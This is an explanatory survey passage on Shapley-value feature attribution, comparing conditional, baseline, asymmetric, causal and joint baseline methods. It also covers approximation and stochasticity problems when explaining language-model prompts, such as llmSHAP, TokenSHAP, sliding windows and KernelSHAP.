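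Sundararajan and Najmi also tested conditional Shapley on data from 442 diabetes patients. The ten features were age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood measurements. They trained a linear model to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, with coefficients of 399, 4.9 and 291, and explained 35% of the variance.

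Across 20 explained inputs, conditional Shapley gave non-zero credit to the seven unused features, while baseline Shapley gave them zero. If all of a patient's values were unique, the unused features would together receive 70% of the credit. The study found no significant failures of demand monotonicity, and it could not test symmetry because neither of its models treated any two features alike.

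### TreeSHAP and the order of splits

One version of TreeSHAP, a popular method for explaining tree models, is meant to estimate conditional Shapley values. When a tree splits on an absent feature, this version averages the two branches, weighting each by the share of training records that went down it. Filom and colleagues show that the results are neither conditional nor averaged-baseline Shapley values, and that this version can rank the features differently for two trees that compute the same function.

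This can break equal credit even when the model and the data are both symmetric. Take f = x₁·x₂ with input (1, 1) and two fair coins that agree 90% of the time. Suppose the tree splits on x₁ first:

- For {1}, the tree follows the branch for x₁ = 1, where 90% of the records have x₂ = 1, so the value is 0.9.
- For {2}, the tree averages a branch with output 0 and a branch with output 1, each with half of the records, so the value is 0.5.

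With v(∅) = 0.45 and v({1, 2}) = 1, the credits for x₁ and x₂ are 0.475 and 0.075. A tree that splits on x₂ first computes the same function but reverses the credits. Conditional and averaged-baseline Shapley both give each feature 0.275. TreeSHAP's other version, now the default, uses a background dataset to estimate averaged-baseline Shapley.

### The case for conditioning

Defenders of conditional Shapley argue that a model's outputs on unrealistic inputs are poor evidence of its real behaviour. Training does not control what a model does on inputs unlike its training data. Frye and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an outlier detector. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. The detector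 classified every point correctly.

A correct explanation of an outlier should give the most credit to the first five features. Averaged-baseline Shapley failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional Shapley failed much less often. Filling in absent features from other records often mixed readings of 0 with readings of 1, so the calculation itself created outliers.

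This is good evidence against averaging for outlier detection, where the goal is to find which features break the usual relationships in the data. It is weaker evidence against averaging for a model such as x₁ + x₂, whose behaviour on unusual inputs is predictable.

The second argument is that credit should reflect what a feature reveals about the prediction, whether or not the model uses it directly. If other features determine a person's sex, a developer can replace sex in the model with a formula based on those features. Every prediction for a real person stays the same, but averaged-baseline Shapley then gives sex zero credit.

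Frye and colleagues tested this with census data. They trained a network to predict income, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same predictions for 98.5% of people. For the second version, averaged-baseline Shapley gave sex an average credit of zero, while the conditional credits were similar for both versions.

Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite conclusion from the same property. If a fairness rule forbids a model from using a feature such as sex, and the model complies, conditional Shapley may still give the feature credit and make the model appear to break the rule. The two sides mean different things by dependence on sex. Averaged-baseline Shapley is better suited to checking whether a model uses sex as an input, and conditional Shapley to checking whether sex helps to predict the model's output.

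Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, also argue that the choice depends on the application. They found that a different value function worked better in each of two applications, credit risk modelling and biological discovery. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) similarly recommends averaging to explain a model and conditioning to explore relationships in the data. In their 2022 survey of algorithms, Chen and colleagues add that averaging is much easier to estimate and helps with debugging, because it can show whether a model uses weight or body mass index.

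Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditioning or averaging by default. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) reports that they once treated averaging as an easy approximation to conditioning, until critics argued that averaging was the better choice because it gives unused features zero credit. The paper mainly uses conditioning. So does *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, on the grounds that outputs for implausible combinations of features have little practical relevance.

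### Asymmetric Shapley values

Equal credit for a feature and its copy may be undesirable if one causes the other. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye and colleagues therefore give up symmetry on purpose. They keep the conditional value function but replace the equal weighting of orders with weights w(π), which are non-negative and sum to 1:

φᵢ = Σ over all orders π of w(π) · [the change in v when i joins the features before it in π].

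Like the random-order methods from cost sharing, these credits still satisfy efficiency, linearity and dummy. Frye and colleagues say that only such weightings satisfy the three axioms, but their claim needs a further condition that rules out negative weights. For example, with two features, weights of 2 and −1 on the two orders also satisfy all three axioms.

The weights encode causal knowledge. The distal version uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects, so a cause receives credit for all the information it carries about the output. The proximate version puts effects before their causes. Neither version requires a complete causal graph, because features with no known causal relationship can appear in any order.

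For the census model, the asymmetric calculation placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex received fairly little credit from conditional Shapley values but the most of any feature from asymmetric ones, equivalent to roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. This is because sex predicts later features such as marital status, occupation and working hours, and the asymmetric values give it credit for that information.

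They also used the method to test for discrimination in two artificial college admissions datasets. In the first, gender affected admission only through the choice of department. In the second, unrecorded referrals also favoured men. Putting department before gender in every order measures what gender adds once the department is known. Gender received zero credit in the first case and non-zero credit in the second. Ordinary Shapley values gave gender non-zero credit in both cases, because both models varied with gender, and so could not distinguish them.

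In a third test, a network detected epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity with 178 time steps. When the orders followed time, the asymmetric Shapley values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary values stayed within a factor of 10 throughout. Each recording starts at an arbitrary moment, so the early steps receive more credit because they come first rather than because they contain more information. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of ordering, because the ordinary values used averaging and the asymmetric values used conditioning.

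Later methods put causal knowledge into the value function instead of the orders. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) presents this approach as more direct and robust, and as able to separate a feature's direct effect from its indirect effect through other features. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate the need for it with a model of salaries. Averaging ignores the effect of education on seniority. Conditioning on education changes not only expected seniority but also expected age, although giving someone a degree cannot change their age. In do-Shapley, v(S) is the expected outcome after an intervention that sets the features in S to their input values, so only the variables those features affect can change.

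To see how the methods differ, suppose feature 1 causes feature 2, which always copies it, and the input is again (1, 1).

| Method | Credits if f = x₁ | Credits if f = x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged-baseline Shapley | ½ and 0 | 0 and ½ |
| Conditional Shapley | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |
| Asymmetric Shapley, cause first | ½ and 0 | ½ and 0 |
| do-Shapley | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |

Asymmetric Shapley gives the cause all the credit even when the model uses only the effect. In that case, do-Shapley divides the credit because setting either feature to 1 raises the output. However, do-Shapley requires the full causal graph, which is rarely known.

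### Joint baseline Shapley

Yeh and colleagues try to respect both the model and the data without conditioning. Their joint baseline value function multiplies the model's output at each mixed input by the probability of that input:

v(S) = f(z)·p(z), where z has input values on S and baseline values elsewhere.

For continuous features, p is the probability density. Unrealistic inputs have a low p, so they have little influence on the credits. The resulting credits are the baseline Shapley credits of the function f·p. Yeh and colleagues derive the value function from seven axioms:

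- Linearity: v is linear in f and in p.
- Symmetry: if f, p, the input and the baseline are all symmetric in i and j, then v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without them.
- Dummy: if neither f nor p depends on feature i, adding i never changes v.
- Null player: v(∅) depends only on f and p at the baseline.
- Efficiency: v(N) − v(∅) = f(x)·p(x) − f(x′)·p(x′).
- Set relevance: v(S) depends only on f and p at points that have the input's values on S.
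- Robustness: if the difference between two models, multiplied by p, is at most ε everywhere, their coalition values differ by at most a constant times ε.

They prove that f·p is the only value function that satisfies all seven axioms. They also say the proof does not need efficiency. However, 2·f·p satisfies the other six axioms as stated, so efficiency is needed to fix the scale.

Equal credit now requires symmetric data as well as a symmetric model and equal baseline entries. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, the input is (1, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), and the probabilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The coalition values are 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so the features receive credits of 0.3 and 0.1, while baseline Shapley gives each feature 1. A feature that the model doesn't use can also receive credit. If f = x₁, feature 2 is an exact copy of feature 1, and the baseline is all zeros,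 only the full coalition has a non-zero value, ½, so each feature receives ¼, as under conditional Shapley.

The credits also sum to a difference in f·p instead of a difference in the model's output. Features can receive non-zero credits even when the model's output is constant, because the credits then describe how the probability changes between the baseline and the input. Someone who wants to know why a score is high may find these credits hard to use.

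The main advantage is robustness to manipulation. Yeh and colleagues trained a network on census data with a deliberate bias related to sex. They then hid the bias by changing the network's behaviour on unlikely inputs, which left over 99% of its predictions on the test data unchanged. The credit assigned to sex fell sharply and became negative under baseline and averaged-baseline Shapley. It fell by more than half under two estimates of conditional Shapley, but only slightly under the joint baseline method.

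Frye and colleagues argue that models with identical behaviour on the data receive identical explanations. The result for conditional Shapley seems to contradict this, but their argument concerns inputs that never occur, while the attack also used inputs that are only rare. Conditioning divides by the probability of the present features, so when that combination of features is rare, the outputs on rare inputs can dominate the mean. For one of the two conditional estimates, the attack was also different, because it targeted the second network, which predicts the coalition values, rather than the model itself.

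Yeh and colleagues also ran a deletion test on 50 photographs, where lower figures are again better.

| Method | Model output times density | Model output alone |
|---|---|---|
| Joint baseline Shapley | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional Shapley, learned | 0.348 | 0.556 |

Each baseline method did best on the quantity it divides, so the test does not show which is better. The methods differed more clearly in training time. Estimating the density took 74 seconds, while training the network that conditional Shapley required took 2,976 seconds. Calculating the credits then took about 1,800 seconds per image with each of the three methods.

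## Language-model prompts and approximate calculation

A word has no natural zero or mean to use as a baseline. Methods that explain a language model's answer to a prompt therefore represent absent words in other ways, some of which do not correspond to any fixed baseline vector. Language models are also slow to run, and their answers to the same prompt can vary randomly, so the calculated Shapley values may be approximate or random. Such values can violate efficiency or give symmetric inputs unequal credit even when the baseline is sound.

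### Deletion, masks and the empty prompt

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a vector called an embedding. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compare five ways to remove tokens:

- delete them and close the gap;
- replace each with a mask token, a special token that stands for a missing word;
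- set their embeddings to zero;
- stop the model from attending to them, while the other tokens keep their positions;
- fill the gaps with plausible tokens from a second language model and average the predictions.

Mask tokens and zero embeddings work like a single baseline with equal entries, because every absent token gets the same replacement. *XU-RS* (2026) uses zero embeddings and keeps the prompt's length unchanged. Filling the gaps with plausible tokens is closer to conditional Shapley. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps the position of a removed token, but lets it hold any token in the vocabulary.

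Hase and colleagues removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how accurately two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, still classified sentence pairs and film reviews. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the tokens with mask tokens or blocked attention to them. Deleting tokens was up to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than blocking attention for RoBERTa on film reviews, and using zero embeddings was up to 10.5 points less accurate than using mask tokens for BERT. Filling the gaps was often more than 10 points less accurate than the best method. These results show how well a model classifies text with missing tokens, but not whether the resulting credits are correct.

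*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses mask tokens in prompts, on the grounds that they cancel a word's meaning without giving the model unfamiliar input. That is doubtful for a model that has not learned what a mask token means. Hase and colleagues imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. A word's credit is the model's output for that word minus its output for the mask token, which never appeared in the training data. The output for the mask token therefore depends largely on the network's random initialisation. When models were trained on inputs with missing tokens, most of the differences between the methods disappeared and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average, but people who explain someone else's model usually cannot retrain it.

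The choice of stand-in for removed tokens may matter less for comparing attribution methods than for the credit each token receives. In a token-removal test, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) switched from zero embeddings to padding tokens, which normally fill unused space. One of the paper's own methods still had the best or tied-best average in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Deleting every word leaves an empty prompt. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses the model's response to this prompt as the "no-information" baseline, since an empty string is still a valid input. If the features are part of a fixed question, however, the empty coalition is that question without those features.

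### Identical words in different positions

Two identical words have equal input values, and using a mask token as the baseline gives them equal baseline entries. They can still receive unequal credit because the model is generally not symmetric in their positions. For example, swapping "dog" and "man" in "the dog bit the man" changes the meaning.

Suppose a simple model scores reviews by adding 1 for each "good" and subtracting 1 for each "bad". It reverses the sign of a word that comes directly after "not" and ignores punctuation. The review "good, not good" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a prompt of mask tokens also scores 0. The first "good" adds 1 to every coalition, so it receives 1. The second adds 1 when "not" is absent and subtracts 1 when "not" is present. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the second "good" receives 0. The word "not" receives −1.

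Deletion causes a further problem because it moves the remaining words. For the review "not bad, good", the same model gives these scores:

| Words kept | Score with masks | Score with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | 0 |
| bad | −1 | −1 |
| good | 1 | 1 |
| not, bad | 1 | 1 |
| not, good | 1 | −1 |
| bad, good | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 2 | 2 |

Masking and deletion differ only for the coalition {not, good}. A mask keeps the two words apart, but deleting "bad" produces "not good". The words "not", "bad" and "good" receive credits of 1, 0 and 1 with masking, and ⅔ each with deletion. Both sets sum to 2, so both satisfy efficiency.

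No fixed baseline vector can reproduce the results of deletion. Replacing "bad" with its baseline value would change only the second entry of the input and leave "good" in third place, whereas deleting "bad" moves "good" into second place and leaves the third empty. The symmetry axiom for models therefore does not apply, since there are no baseline entries to compare. The axioms for the game still hold, because deletion gives every coalition a value.

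Deletion guarantees equal credit in one case, when identical words are next to each other. In "very very good", deleting either "very" leaves the same text. The two words are therefore interchangeable in the game and receive equal credit, even if the model treats their positions differently. If words are masked instead of deleted, the two texts differ, so the credits may differ too. The guarantee also fails if other text separates the words, because the remaining text can then depend on which one was deleted.

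Replacing characters can also change how the text is split into tokens. The DNA model DNABERT-2 reads groups of letters as tokens. In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), random sequences of 512 letters averaged 111.5 tokens. Replacing 300 of the letters with N, one at a time, raised the average to 445.9. Masking letters therefore differs from replacing tokens with a fixed baseline.

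Other methods build position into the definition of a feature. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores each token of a source text together with the words before it. To explain a token in the model's answer, it searches for stored tokens with a similar preceding context. A coalition of these entries has value 1 if the most similar entries in it predict the answer token, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the answer is "blue", only the most similar entry counts, and the entries in order of similarity are "blue", "red" and "blue". The credits are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, so the same word gets more credit where its context is closer to that of the answer. Removing an entry takes it out of the search but leaves the prompt unchanged, so the credits do not directly measure how the language model would respond without the word.

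### llmSHAP and random answers

Most applications of language models draw each answer at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot and colleagues studied how this affects the Shapley axioms. They send the model a prompt containing only the features in a coalition and turn its answer into a number. In their experiments, a second network converts this answer and the model's original answer to the full prompt into vectors, and the number is the cosine similarity between them. If the full prompt scores 1 and the empty prompt 0.3, the credits should sum to the difference, 0.7.

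They compare four attribution methods:

- Shapley with fresh answers uses the Shapley formula and asks the model again each time a coalition appears in it.
- Shapley with cached answers stores one value for each coalition and reuses it.
- The sliding-window method calculates Shapley values within small groups of neighbouring features.
- The counterfactual method removes one feature from the full prompt and gives it credit for the resulting drop in value.

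Their table of axioms is as follows:

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh answers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, cached answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual | No | Yes | Yes |

The usual proof of efficiency cancels each intermediate coalition value against itself, which works only if the value is the same each time. Suppose features a and b each have a value of 0.5 alone and 1 together, while the empty prompt scores 0 or 0.4 at random. The formula uses the empty prompt once for each feature. If it scores 0 in the calculation for a and 0.4 in the calculation for b, the credits are

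- feature a: ½·(0.5 − 0) + ½·(1 − 0.5) = 0.5,
- feature b: ½·(0.5 − 0.4) + ½·(1 − 0.5) = 0.3.

They sum to 0.8, but efficiency requires either 1 or 0.6, depending on the score of the empty prompt.

The example also casts doubt on the table's claim that fresh answers preserve symmetry. Features a and b have the same value alone, yet they receive different credits. Naudot and colleagues prove symmetry by treating the value function as fixed, but efficiency would also hold under that assumption. The dummy axiom can fail for the same reason, since an irrelevant feature can receive credit when two answers differ by chance.

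Caching solves the problem by storing one value for each coalition, which turns the random answers into an ordinary game. In the example, the stored value of the empty prompt is either 0, which gives each feature 0.5, or 0.4, which gives each 0.3. All the axioms then hold exactly for that game.

But these properties hold for the stored values, not for the model's typical behaviour. Suppose a alone and b alone each score 0.4 or 0.6 at random, with the same probabilities for both. If the cache stores 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, their credits differ by 0.2, although their scores have the same distribution. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers for each coalition reduces the noise, but it restores efficiency only if the calculation uses the same average each time that coalition appears.

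### Why the sliding window loses two axioms

The sliding-window method saves time by varying only a few neighbouring features at once. It keeps every feature outside the window, calculates Shapley values for those inside, and moves the window along by one feature. Each feature's final credit is its average Shapley value over the windows that contain it. The method is the same as the counterfactual method when the window holds one feature, and gives ordinary Shapley values when it holds them all.

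Naudot and colleagues show that the method violates efficiency and symmetry with a game of four features, a, b, c and d. The coalitions {a, b} and {b, c} are worth 1, all four features together are worth 2, and every other coalition is worth 0. Features a and c are interchangeable. With a window of two features, the calculation gives:

- In the window {a, b}, c and d are always present. The value is 2 if both a and b are present and 0 otherwise, so each receives 1.
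- In the window {b, c}, the same happens with a and d always present, so b and c each receive 1.
- In the window {c, d}, a and b are always present. The value is 1 with neither c nor d, 0 with one of them and 2 with both, so each receives ½.

The averages are 1, 1, ¾ and ½. They sum to 3.25 instead of 2, and a receives more than c because c is also in the last window. The exact Shapley values are ½, ⅔, ½ and ⅓. The paper gives ½, ½, ¼ and 0 for the sliding window, but those figures leave out the features outside each window, which the paper's algorithm keeps. Both versions violate efficiency and symmetry.

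*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes a family of methods that helps explain this result. Each method gives a feature a weighted average of its marginal contributions. These averages always satisfy linearity and the dummy axiom, but they need not satisfy efficiency or symmetry. In the sliding-window method, the weights depend on a feature's position in the prompt, so interchangeable features can receive different credit.

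The counterfactual method gives every feature the same weights, so it keeps symmetry, but its attributions can add up to the wrong total. If two features are worth 1 together and 0 otherwise, removing either one lowers the value by 1, so each receives 1 and the total is 2 instead of 1.

Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask for the most likely disease, treating each symptom as a feature. They used gpt-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2, which makes its answers only slightly random, and a sliding window of three symptoms. As the number of symptoms changed, Shapley values computed from cached answers agreed most consistently with those computed from fresh answers. The sliding window was less consistent, and the counterfactual method varied most.

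The test measured agreement between the lists of credits by cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size. In the four-feature game, the sliding-window credits have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the exact values, even though their total is wrong and a and c receive different credit. The reference credits were also random, because they came from fresh answers. High agreement in this test is therefore no evidence that a method satisfies efficiency or symmetry.

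The approximations need far fewer model calls, however. With ten features, the full Shapley calculation takes 10,240 calls if it queries the model afresh each time and 1,024 if it caches answers. A window of three features takes at most 64 with caching, and the counterfactual method takes 11. In tests with four to ten symptoms, running time grew exponentially for both Shapley versions and roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms for the two faster methods.

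### Deep SHAP and the order of multiplication

Approximations can also give symmetric inputs unequal credit when the model is deterministic and the baseline has equal entries. Deep SHAP, a fast method for neural networks, divides credit layer by layer, starting at the output. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the problem with the product x₁·x₂·x₃, using an input of ones and a baseline of zeros.

Suppose the network first calculates p = x₁·x₂ and then p·x₃. Both p and x₃ rise from 0 to 1, so each receives ½. The method then divides p's credit equally between x₁ and x₂, so the final credits for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are ¼, ¼ and ½. If the network instead calculates x₁·(x₂·x₃), the credits are ½, ¼ and ¼. Both networks compute the same function, and exact baseline Shapley gives each feature ⅓.

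Efficiency holds because each layer passes on exactly the credit it receives. Symmetry fails because the calculation treats x₁ and x₂ as a block. It gives the same result as averaging over only the four orders in which those two features are next to each other:

- 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, where feature 3 comes last and receives 1;
- 3, 1, 2, where feature 2 receives 1;
- 3, 2, 1, where feature 1 receives 1.

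The exact calculation also includes the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1, so each feature comes last equally often. The four-order average is an Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players in groups. Chen and colleagues note that the SHAP software uses the Owen value in a method called PartitionExplainer. Grouping words into phrases can be reasonable, but can also give a word on its own more credit than an equally important word in a phrase.

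### Sampling orders and coalitions

Exact Shapley values for a 20-word prompt require the model's output for more than a million coalitions of words, so software usually estimates them from a sample. For example, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) samples orders of the inputs to explain how language models classify financial data, with a setting that cuts the number of model calls to a fifth.

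Efficiency holds exactly if all features use the same sampled orders and every coalition has a fixed value, because the contributions in each order sum to the correct total. Symmetry holds only on average. For x₁·x₂·x₃, the feature that comes last in an order receives the full credit of 1. If the three features come last in 5, 3 and 2 of ten sampled orders, their credits are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The difference between two of the credits has a standard deviation of about 0.08 with 100 orders and about 0.008 with 10,000.

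Adding the reverse of each order often makes the estimates more accurate, but does not guarantee equal credit. For example, the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse give credits of ½, 0 and ½. To compare two features, one can instead repeat each sampled order with those two swapped. If they are interchangeable in the game, their estimated credits will be exactly equal.

Some methods draw separate orders for each feature, so they also lose exact efficiency. In the same example, the features might come last in 5, 4 and 2 of their own ten orders, giving credits that sum to 1.1. The advantage, as Chen and colleagues explain, is that these methods can draw more samples for the features whose contributions vary most.

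KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of orders. It fits the credits so that, for each sampled coalition, the members' credits plus the empty coalition's value come as close as possible to the coalition's value. It also requires all features' credits to sum to the correct total. This constraint guarantees efficiency for any sample, but a small sample can still violate the other axioms. Suppose the model is x₁·x₂ with an unused third feature, again with an input of ones and a baseline of zeros. If the sample contains only {1} and {2}, which both have value 0, the best fit gives features 1 and 2 no credit. The constraint then gives the full credit of 1 to the unused feature, which would always receive 0 if orders were sampled instead.

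*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses a simpler estimate for prompts. It deletes the absent tokens and measures how similar the new answer's words are to the original's. A token's credit is the average similarity for sampled prompts that contain it minus the average for those that don't. Even when the sample includes every coalition, this gives the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, rather than the Shapley value. For x₁·x₂·x₃, it gives each feature ¼, so the credits sum to ¾ instead of 1.

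At its lowest sampling setting, the method uses only prompts with one token missing. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, and deleting the first leaves the similarity at 1, while deleting either of the others lowers it to 0.4. Before a final normalisation, the credits are −0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. They sum to 0, as they always do at this setting. The first token receives negative credit even though deleting it has no effect. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that their method separated original words from randomly inserted ones better than random scores did, with an average difference of 0.033 compared with 0.017. That test concerns the ranking of words, so it would not detect a wrong total.

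Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on tree models, for which they could calculate the exact credits. With 10 and 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled coalition with its complement was the most accurate. With 280 features, methods that sample separately for each feature did best, even though their credits are not guaranteed to sum to the correct total.

Dividing the missing or excess amount equally among all the features corrects the total, and Chen and colleagues report that it always brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values overall. The adjustment changes every credit by the same amount, so symmetric features with unequal estimates remain unequal. It also gives part of the correction to features the model ignores, even if their estimated credit was correctly 0.
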